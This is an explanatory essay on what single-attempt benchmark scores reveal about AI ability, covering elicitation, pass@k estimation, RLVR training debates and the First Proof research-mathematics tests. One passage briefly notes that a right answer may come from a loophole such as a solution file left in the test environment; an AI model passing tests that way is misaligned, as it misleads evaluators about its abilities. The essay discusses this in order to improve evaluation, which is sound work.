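# Do Single-Attempt Benchmark Results Show What AI Systems Cannot Do?

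## What does a single-attempt score measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, governments and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and judge what those systems can do. Many benchmarks follow a single-attempt protocol, in which the system gets one try at each task and cannot resubmit. The score is the share of tasks the system got right. Sometimes the system cannot do the tasks it got wrong, but in other cases it solves the same task when someone rewords the prompt, allows more computing time or runs it again.

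Several papers from 2026 study a simple question in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question 20 times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, with no other instructions. The model got it wrong every time. Jo then added an outline called STAR, which has the model write down the situation, task, action and result before it concludes, and the success rate rose to 85 percent. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked, without the outline, raised the rate only to 30 percent.

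Sonnet 4.5's failure can be interpreted in two ways: either the model had everything it needed and the bare prompt failed to draw it out, or spotting the unstated requirement is the ability being tested, and a model that needs a nudge to consider the goal lacks it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) leans towards the second view. It attributes the error to a "salience bias", in which the distance in the question pulls the answer towards walking, and shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake. The STAR fix was also fragile. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), STAR scored 100 percent on its own but between 0 and 30 percent inside a complex prompt from a working product.

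"It can't do this" can easily mean either that Sonnet 4.5 could not work out where the car has to be or that it fails to work this out unprompted. Jo's 85 percent is enough to refute the first claim but is no evidence against the second, which 20 failures out of 20 support rather well.

### Why the same prompt can succeed and fail

Running the bare prompt again would probably not have helped Sonnet 4.5. It does help with many other tasks, because a language model's output is a sample. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. An early draw can change the reasoning that follows, so the same prompt may produce a correct proof on one run and a flawed one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Even at temperature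 zero, where the software should always pick the most likely token, outputs vary for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators.

*FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark of that name, a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems through OpenAI's web app and six through Epoch's own software. Only four were the same, so the two runs together solved eight. Some of that difference may come from the change of set-up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a later and clearer example. It describes ten extra runs of GPT-5.4, and in one of them the model solved a problem that no model had solved before. Anyone who had looked at only one of the other nine runs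 would have recorded a failure on that problem.

### The terms

An attempt, which NAAIMES calls a trial, is one complete run of a system on a task, ending in a graded answer. The protocol is everything the evaluator fixes: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, any feedback, the scoring rule and the inference budget (the tokens, money or time the system may use on a task). A harness, or scaffold, is software around the model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools, manages its memory and may check its work.

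Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model has after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several methods: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

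The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given protocol and its score under the best known elicitation within stated resource limits. With Jo's fullest prompt, the model answered the car wash question correctly every time, so the gap for the bare prompt was 100 points, and closing it took some extra text. This extreme figure comes from a single question and an older model.

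Evaluators do not always aim to close the gap. NAAIMES recommends identical scoring for every model, but lets the way answers are produced depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. A fixed prompt is suitable for testing how a model performs with that prompt, but it provides little evidence of what the model can do if the prompt happens to suit the model badly.

### What a ban on iteration forbids

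"One attempt" sounds like a complete rule, but it leaves open which of four activities the evaluator has ruled out.

- Fresh retries: the system starts the task again from the beginning, with no memory of the earlier attempt. It learns nothing between tries and simply gets more draws. Evaluators write pass@1 for the chance that one attempt succeeds and pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* does.
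- Self-revision: the system goes back over its answer and changes it, with no outside word on whether it was right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, built one condition of an AISI experiment this way. After each submission the model saw only a note that its answer had been saved, and it could then refine the answer or try something else.
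- Revision after correctness feedback: in the other condition of that experiment the model learned whether each submission was correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. Each verdict is information the model did not produce.
- Tools inside the attempt: the system runs code, searches the literature or tests a partial result before it submits anything.

A protocol can forbid any of these and allow the rest, so the amount of work that fits inside one attempt varies widely, even within one benchmark. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof challenges from theoretical computer science, a direct run is one call to the model, with its output capped at 128,000 tokens. A run of an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools, may go through 20 outer iterations, pursue six proof goals at once in each, and spend 10 rounds of discussion on every goal. The benchmark's first-run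 score counts these up to 1,200 rounds as one run.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each AI agent one attempt at each of 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In each attempt, the agent could work for up to 72 hours, spend up to 300 dollars, delegate to subagents, and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to submit its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it could also use Lean while it worked. So although only one submission was graded, the agent could check drafts as often as its budget allowed, which gave it nearly unlimited feedback on correctness. By contrast, First Proof, a series of tests on unpublished research mathematics that began with a one-shot protocol in February 2026, takes proofs in ordinary prose, which no compiler can check.

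A score also leaves out more of what happened when the attempt is long. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes two runs of a system in which a controller directs several workers. In one run, no worker produces a correct proof. In the other, a correct proof is in memory, but the controller submits a flawed revision of it. Both runs score zero. In the second, the system could find the proof but failed to recognise it, which is a real weakness, though a different one from being unable to prove the theorem.

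### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky introduced a distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. An adult who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, people who know the grammar lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory.

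Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mostly in image recognition, and drew on studies of infants and animals for the method. Infants drop their toys with no sign of expecting them to fall, which could be due to ignorance of gravity or just poor control of their hands. So psychologists used a test that didn't require hands. They showed infants objects that seemed to float, and the infants stared longer at those than at objects resting on a surface, which showed that they already knew about gravity. The same method can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts cannot form the sounds, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the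 grammar. Firestone argues that it became safer to conclude that the competence was missing once the failure remained without the obvious obstacle.

Later work on AI evaluation still uses this idea. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone and a finding by Hu and Frank that a task's incidental demands can mask what a model is able to do. Human scores on AI benchmarks need the same care. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, warns that its averages come from online workers at a particular rate of pay, and that better incentives or a stricter time limit might have changed them. It says that the answer to whether any person can solve a given puzzle should depend less on such conditions.

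A rival view drops the hidden competence and treats every score as a fact about a model and a protocol together. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, write it this way:

$$c_m(x, y; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_m(\cdot \mid x, \pi)}\,[\,h(r, y)\,]$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ the question, $y$ the reference answer and $\pi$ the protocol. The model's response $r$ is a random draw from the distribution $p_m$, which depends on both the question and the protocol, and $h$ grades the response between 0 and 1. The quantity $c_m$ is therefore the average grade the model would get if it answered the same question repeatedly under the same protocol. A single attempt gives one draw from that distribution, usually graded 0 or 1. For Sonnet 4.5 and the car wash, Jo's 20 trials put $c_m$ near 0 under the bare prompt and near 0.85 under STAR. On this view, there is no other underlying value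 for the test to measure.

Song and colleagues conclude that capability is "not a protocol-free constant", and they propose averaging over the protocols a model is likely to meet in use. An evaluator who wants to know the best a model can do would instead take the highest value of $c_m$ within a stated budget. How much the choice matters depends on the task. When Song and colleagues varied the system prompt in ordinary ways on three multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard deviation of a model's overall score ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points, which is much smaller than the swing on the car wash question.

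The relative view is easier to measure, and it avoids arguments about what a model can "really" do with no conditions attached. But it doesn't explain why a result under one protocol should carry over to another, and people mostly want benchmark results that do. Under either view, researchers can still follow Firestone's procedure of finding the constraint that might be causing the failure, removing it, and testing again.

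### "Can" needs a budget

A test can remove too many constraints. Suppose the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a one in a thousand chance on each try, so with unlimited tries it will almost certainly find the answer, but this wouldn't show that it can do mathematics. If it also learns which guesses were wrong, it needs at most a thousand tries. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, which would have made multiple-choice questions worthless when the model also got feedback. They filtered such questions out of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks they used. By contrast, random guessing won't produce a long proof in any feasible number of tries.

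Repeated attempts do not let real models solve every problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, solved 46 percent of the problems at least once in 32 runs. Saying that GPT-5 can solve 46 percent is misleading unless the 32 runs are mentioned.

A score depends on the information and tools available to the system, as well as on money and attempts. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes what a system could do in principle, given the information it receives and the actions open to it, from what it can do within a stated budget. More reasoning or search brings performance closer to the in-principle limit, while new evidence or a new tool can change the limit itself. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when two randomly set switches are in different positions, and the system sees only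 one switch. It will be right half the time, however long it reasons. If it also saw the other switch, it could be right every time, provided the budget covered the reasoning. The score doesn't show whether a failure came from missing information or too small a budget, and more computing time fixes only the second problem.

### What success and failure each establish

When Lean's checker accepts a model's proof in FrontierMath Erdős, the model can prove that statement with those tools for 300 dollars or less, however many times it failed before. Successes on other benchmarks need more careful interpretation, because a right answer may come from memory or from a loophole, such as a solution file left in the test environment. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. It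 may have solved the problem without the ability the author meant to test.

A failure shows much less than a success does. In the September 2026 results for FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and four other models scored zero. Those four models could have scored zero because they had no way to solve any of the problems. A model could also fail because it found an argument but could not rebuild in Lean the standard results the argument relied on, a possibility that Adamczewski and Bloom raise themselves, or because the money ran out halfway.

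A failed attempt is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed. To take an example from Firestone, a monolingual English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin needs no second trial, because someone who knew Mandarin would hardly ever fail to follow it. But a system that can find a hard proof might still fail on most attempts if its budget is tight.

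## How much can be inferred from one failure?

Suppose a system can prove a certain theorem on one attempt in twenty. An evaluator who runs it once will probably see a failure, and would also see one if the system had no chance of proving the theorem. If the evaluator thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, one failure should raise the probability that the system has no chance from 50 percent to only 51, because a system with a one-in-twenty chance also fails 95 percent of the time. If the alternative were a system that succeeds nine times in ten, the same failure would raise the probability to 91 percent.

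That calculation needs a starting guess. Statisticians can avoid the guess by working out which success rates would make the observed failures very unlikely. If the system succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95 percent confidence, the evaluator can rule out every $p$ for which that probability is below 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

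The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good once $n$ reaches a few dozen, and for shorter runs the exact formula gives these bounds:

| Failures in a row | Success rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 5 | above 45% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 32 | above 8.9% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 256 | above 1.2% |

A single failure therefore rules out almost nothing. Even ten attempts at the theorem would all fail about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and the evaluator would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of that below 5 percent.

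GPT-5 failed 32 times on each of the FrontierMath problems it never solved, which is consistent with a success rate of almost 9 percent on any one of them. But few of these problems can have a rate that high. If GPT-5 had a 9 percent chance on every one, it would have solved about 95 percent of them at least once in the 32 runs.

The bound also applies only to the protocol that produced the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 failures on the car wash question rule out a success rate above 14 percent with the bare prompt, but not with Jo's STAR outline.

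### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator who wants to know pass@5 could run a model five times on each task and note whether any run succeeded. This gives one yes or no per task, which is very noisy. The usual method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), makes better use of a larger number of runs. Run the model $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ of those runs would contain no success. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ runs and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways to choose only failures, so the estimate is

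$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With ten runs, two successes and $k = 5$, there are 252 possible sets of five runs, of which 56 contain only failures. The estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78.

The attempts in each set of $k$ runs are independent, so the probability that they all fail is $(1-p)^k$. The formula averages over all such sets, so its expected value is exactly the true pass@k. A simpler method is to use the observed success rate of 0.2 as $p$ and compute $1 - 0.8^5$, which gives 0.67. This method gives too low an estimate on average because the curve $(1-p)^k$ bends upwards. Underestimating $p$ slightly raises the estimated chance of total failure by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

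When all ten runs fail, the formula gives a pass@5 of zero. But ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, and at that rate the true pass@5 would be 78 percent. A report that gives a pass@5 of zero should therefore also give the number of runs.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each score 50 percent on 100 tasks. Model A always solves the same 50 tasks and never solves the others, while Model B has a 50 percent chance on every task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) uses this pair to show how much an average can leave out. Given ten attempts per task, Model A still solves 50 percent, while Model B solves 99.9 percent ($1 - 0.5^{10}$). A failed attempt therefore shows that Model A cannot do the task, but does not show this for Model B.

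The evaluator can't tell from a single run's score which model they have, but a second run would make it fairly obvious. Model A would fail the same 50 tasks again, while Model B would solve about 25 tasks both times, 50 once and 25 not at all.

Real models are a mixture of the two. If a model lacks a necessary fact or reliably misreads the question, another attempt at the task will probably fail for the same reason. So an evaluator can't calculate from a benchmark average what ten or a thousand attempts would achieve. The calculation gives 99.9 percent for both Model A and Model B, which is badly wrong for Model A.

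A model's average success rate on a benchmark can be a poor guide to its chance of solving a particular problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models of the time up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on a single attempt. If its chance had been the same on every problem, it would have solved about 86 percent of them in 10,000 attempts. It actually solved 7.1 percent. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems with 10,000 attempts at each, which puts their success rate on any one problem below about 0.03 percent.

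*Large Language Monkeys* is better known for reporting large gains from repeated attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system fixed 43 percent. Repeated attempts with a weaker model were sometimes cheaper too. In the same agent framework, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for about 11 dollars in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24 percent for 39 dollars. These models are now very old, and the AI Security Institute has since tested retries on much stronger ones.

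*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the gains were so slow and lasted so long. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each extra attempt. Across a whole benchmark, the improvement follows a much slower power law, because the model has only a tiny chance of solving a long tail of the problems on any one attempt. Two benchmarks with the same pass@1 can have very different tails, so the only way to find pass@k is to run the attempts.

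### What the Capability Frontier's 82 percent means

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks. The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", does not measure how much single attempts miss for any one model.

Fowler and colleagues compare the best single model on each benchmark with an imaginary selector that knows which of the 21 models is most likely to get each question right. With only a few runs per question, a naive calculation overstates the selector's accuracy because some models do well by luck. If all 21 models had exactly a 50 percent chance on a question and each tried it ten times, the luckiest would get about eight correct answers, and the calculation would put the selector's accuracy at almost 80 percent instead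 of 50. To correct for this, they measure how the estimate falls as the number of runs grows and extrapolate to an unlimited number. They also fit a statistical model of how difficult each question is and how good each model is at each topic. The correction was small on average, lowering the selector's accuracy from 89.4 to 88.8 percent, but it was 4.5 points on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench.

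The best single models averaged 82.4 percent. Fowler and colleagues had all 21 models answer every question ten times and assumed a free and perfect judge that would find a correct answer if any of the 210 was correct. That raised the average to 95.2 percent. The headline figure of 82 percent is the resulting cut in the error rate, averaged over the benchmarks. (The conference abstract of *The Capability Frontier* calls this an "accuracy improvement", with "reduction in error rate" in brackets.) This averaging gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that models had almost solved. A rise from 97.4 to 100 percent on a set of Python exercises counts as a 100 percent improvement, while BigCodeBench's rise from 35.8 to 77.5 percent counts as 65.

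The abstract also describes the comparison as "at matched cost", but the paper's cost figures don't support this for the 82 percent. The best single model cost $0.17 on average, while the 210 answers cost $9.34, about 55 times as much, not counting the cost of any judge.

Most of the gain came from using other models. One attempt from each of the 21 models was enough to reach 91.7 percent, and the other nine attempts from each added 3.5 points. Some of the gain also came from guessing. Accuracy reached 100 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. A program that chose at random would also reach 100 percent if it had 210 tries at each question and a judge that always recognized the right answer. The paper is good evidence that different models fail on different questions, but much weaker evidence that a particular model could have answered the questions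 it got wrong.

### Does training add ability or only raise pass@1?

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. This raises single-attempt scores a lot. In 2025, researchers began to argue about whether the trained model can do anything that the base model it started from could not.

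Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that reinforcement learning mostly can't expand a model's reasoning capacity. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. The share of training problems the model solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent. On problems it had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent and pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Among other models, including ones for coding and visual problems, the trained version also led with few attempts, but the base version overtook it with many.

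The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In the range of coding problems that Yue and colleagues list, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts.

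If this is right, RLVR is mainly a very effective kind of elicitation. The base model got about 90 percent of the problems wrong on a given attempt, but it could already solve most of those.

Some of the base model's successes may have been luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would solve about 64 percent of the problems. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning on 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on five of six from AIME. This is reassuring, but six AIME problems is a small sample.

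Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the check much broader by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by RLVR. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model no longer caught up with the trained one, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model had little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts. However, a small model's judgement of competition mathematics is still weaker evidence than a person's.

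Several papers from 2026 try to explain how training could do both things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that errors compound over a long argument. A hypothetical model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete a 50-step argument about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the rate per step to 95 percent, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. It can then solve a problem that was previously out of reach, even though training only made its existing skills more reliable.

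Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked directly for new problems of this kind. They found that some problems on which a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR training. A larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. Chen and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A typical training run samples eight attempts per problem, and a problem with even one success in eight already has a pass@256 of nearly 100 percent. More training on it can only narrow the range of solutions the model tries. When they trained only on problems with no successes in the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

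These results are fairly strong evidence that RLVR can add to what a base model can do. But 256 failures are still consistent with a success rate of 1.2 percent, so some of the newly solved problems may be ones the base model could already solve, though rarely.

The losses occur because training makes a model use some strategies more often and others less. Suppose one strategy solves 80 percent of problems and another solves the remaining 20 percent. A model that uses each half the time has a pass@1 of 50 percent and a pass@10 of 99.9 percent. If training makes it use the broader strategy 90 percent of the time, pass@1 rises to 74 percent. But its chance of solving a problem that needs the narrower strategy falls from 50 to 10 percent per attempt, and pass@10 falls to 93 percent. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves more generally that if every strategy is the only one that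 works on some problems, any increase in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The base model then overtakes the trained one at large $k$ if the loss falls on the hardest problems, but it need not if a strategy that training favours also works on those problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the losses in problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling the right one. Liu goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the set of solvable problems. The mathematics behind that conclusion assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, not how well the strategy works. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes the kind of improvement this assumption excludes.

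*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an intermediate consensus that training mostly sharpens what the base model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The experiments by Yue, Wen, Chen and their colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters and little training by current standards, so they don't show how much ability today's leading models have gained from much longer training. In all of these experiments, though, a single attempt greatly understated how many problems the base models could get right within a few hundred tries.

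### Lucky guesses and missing checkers

A high pass@k is evidence of ability only if the successes come from doing the task. Dragoi and colleagues tested a base model on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. The model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but this shows very little about its ability, because random guessing among the 30 answers would solve 97 percent of the problems within 100 attempts.

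They propose reporting the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least some threshold $\tau$, which they call Cover@τ and write as $G(\tau)$. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

When $k = 1$, all success-rate thresholds have the same weight. When $k = 100$, more than 99 percent of the weight falls on thresholds below 5 percent, so pass@100 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds. Across five types of mathematics problem, the base model succeeded at least 20 percent of the time on 15 percent of the problems, but at least 80 percent of the time on only 1 percent. For the best trained model, the shares were 34 and 23 percent.

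One response is to keep $k$ small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, on the grounds that more attempts mostly give flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer. But a small $k$ can miss a real ability, because a model that really can solve a problem 1 percent of the time will succeed within 32 attempts only about 28 percent of the time. The limit is much less useful when the answer is hard to guess, as with a long proof or a program that has to pass thorough tests. When the answer is easy to guess, reading the reasoning is a better remedy than a small $k$. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that over 90 percent were sound. That share may be lower on harder problems, since *Examining False Positives under Inference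 Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that correct answers with wrong reasoning became more common as benchmarks got harder, and that drawing more samples did not remove them.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 10 percent chance of writing a correct program and a 5 percent chance of writing a wrong one that passes the tests anyway. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct two times in three, however many attempts are allowed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this caps what retries can achieve, so a weak model may never match a strong model's first attempt. When they counted the harm done by wrong answers that pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the wrong outputs of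 stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and adding more language models as judges can make things worse if the judges share blind spots.

People who use a model often have no way to check which of its answers are correct. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems, and at least one attempt was correct for 98.4 percent of the problems. When they picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers, the best method was correct on 41.4 percent. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

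This is a serious objection to using pass@k to forecast how useful a model will be, and many users need a reliable model in any case. The objection matters less to whether a failure shows inability. A model that produces a sound proof once in a hundred attempts can produce the proof, even if it can't tell which attempt was sound. For dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer system, the model's inability to tell which attempt succeeded is little reassurance, because the attacker finds out which one worked.

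Graders can also reject correct answers, and then even a long run of failures does not show that the model cannot solve the problem. When Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the CodeContests tests, 35 of 122 problems had a correct solution that failed. In their sample of 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one at least once. It failed the remaining problem in all 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem turned out to be wrong.

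## What happened when AI systems got one shot at research mathematics?

AI systems are unlikely to pass a test that asks for proofs by guessing, but an expert has to read every answer, so repeated runs take a lot of expert time. First Proof has given AI systems three batches of ten unpublished research problems. In February 2026, the best public models solved two of the ten with one-shot queries. In October, a newer model solved seven with one query per problem, and a more elaborate system solved nine.

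### Batch 1: the public models and the companies' own

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, set ten questions that had come up in their research. They had proved each one in about five pages or less but had not put the proofs online. Many were lemmas, which are steps towards a larger theorem. The group published the questions with encrypted answers in early February, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the answers on 13 February.

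In their own tests, the mathematicians did not interact with the systems or re-run any query. They wrote that under those rules the best public systems "struggle to answer many of our questions". They also expected interaction to produce better answers, so they did not present the failures as a limit on what the systems could do.

On 4 and 5 February, Abouzaid and colleagues put the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They used two prompts with each model, one of which told it not to search the web. An appendix from March describes the answers in detail and comments on the best one for each question. Because there were four combinations of model and prompt, the February results are closer to the best of four attempts than to a single attempt.

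The best AI answers to two questions were correct. On question 10, about solving a large system of equations efficiently, Tammy Kolda judged the AI solution better than her own because it needed less computation. She later found its main idea in an earlier paper, which the solution did not cite. On question 9, Joe Kileel judged one answer essentially correct, but other runs wrongly concluded that the algebraic relations he had asked for do not exist. The best answers to question 5 stated the right theorem and followed the right outline, but some details of the proofs were sketchy or garbled.

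A short follow-up message might have helped with some of the remaining failures. Question 3 required a random process with a particular long-run behaviour, not built from the formula for that behaviour. The models used the formula anyway, following a standard recipe that works for any target behaviour. Question 2 required a single function that works for a whole family of cases, but some runs found a different function for each case, which is much easier.

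For two other failed questions, a retry would have needed a new idea. ChatGPT's reply to question 6 was that it could not answer. Its attempt at question 4, an inequality about polynomials, followed a plan that Nikhil Srivastava says cannot succeed. The overall results were about what Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected. He told Scientific American that he had predicted two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

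OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that its attempts at five questions (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its answer to question 2 at first, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and outside analysis. The public models had already solved questions 9 and 10 and come close on question 5, so the clearest gains were on questions 4 and 6.

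More attempts may have helped with those two, but the model was also still being trained. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says it solved questions 9 and 10 at the start, question 6 later, and question 4 two days after that. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions they picked the best of a few attempts themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The proofs are good evidence of what that model could do with that much help, but weak evidence of what ChatGPT 5.2 Pro would have done with more attempts.

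Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Aletheia drafts, checks and corrects a solution in a loop on its own, and can search the web. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that it seems to have solved six of the ten problems, although experts disagreed about one of the proofs.

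Aletheia produced two answers to question 7, which asks whether a certain kind of symmetry group can be the fundamental group of a certain kind of space. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classifies one as invalid, because of a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and the other as valid. The public models' answers had relied on a false lemma, and Shmuel Weinberger, who set the question, explains that any proof that takes their approach must fail. An AI system could answer the question, but a single answer from Aletheia could easily have suggested that it couldn't.

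### Batch 2: ten problems that had already beaten the models

For the second batch, the organisers wanted a formal benchmark. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they collected problems from other mathematicians, with proofs of up to eight pages. In late April, the contributors gave their problems to ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, to screen out any that a standard approach or a nearby published result would settle. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the benchmark.

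About a month later, AI systems solved seven of those ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of them with one prompt per problem. The contributors had not screened the problems with this model because OpenAI did not offer it on terms guaranteeing that the company would keep no copy of them. The model also had more time. It averaged about 39 minutes on the nine problems with recorded times, so a 30-minute limit would have cut off at least some of its answers.

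This kind of screening can make models look weaker than they are. Suppose a model can solve ten of 20 candidate problems half the time and the other ten never. If the organisers run it once on each problem and drop whatever it solves, about five problems go, and its score on the remaining 15 is zero because every problem it solved was removed. On a second run it would solve two or three of them. This effect was probably small in Batch 2. First Proof dropped only two problems at this stage, out of around 20 candidates by Gilbert's count in *First Proof, Second Proof*, and it dropped both because the models had found published results that settled or nearly settled them. The stronger model and the longer time limit probably explain most of the change.

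The official rules gave each system one attempt at the ten problems. It had 24 hours to return written solutions, with no outside interaction. First Proof ran the systems itself on rented servers, which prevented the human steering that had made the February results hard to interpret. It accepted only systems built on public models, which excluded unreleased models like OpenAI's. But it didn't limit tokens or model calls, so a system could revise its drafts repeatedly before submitting them.

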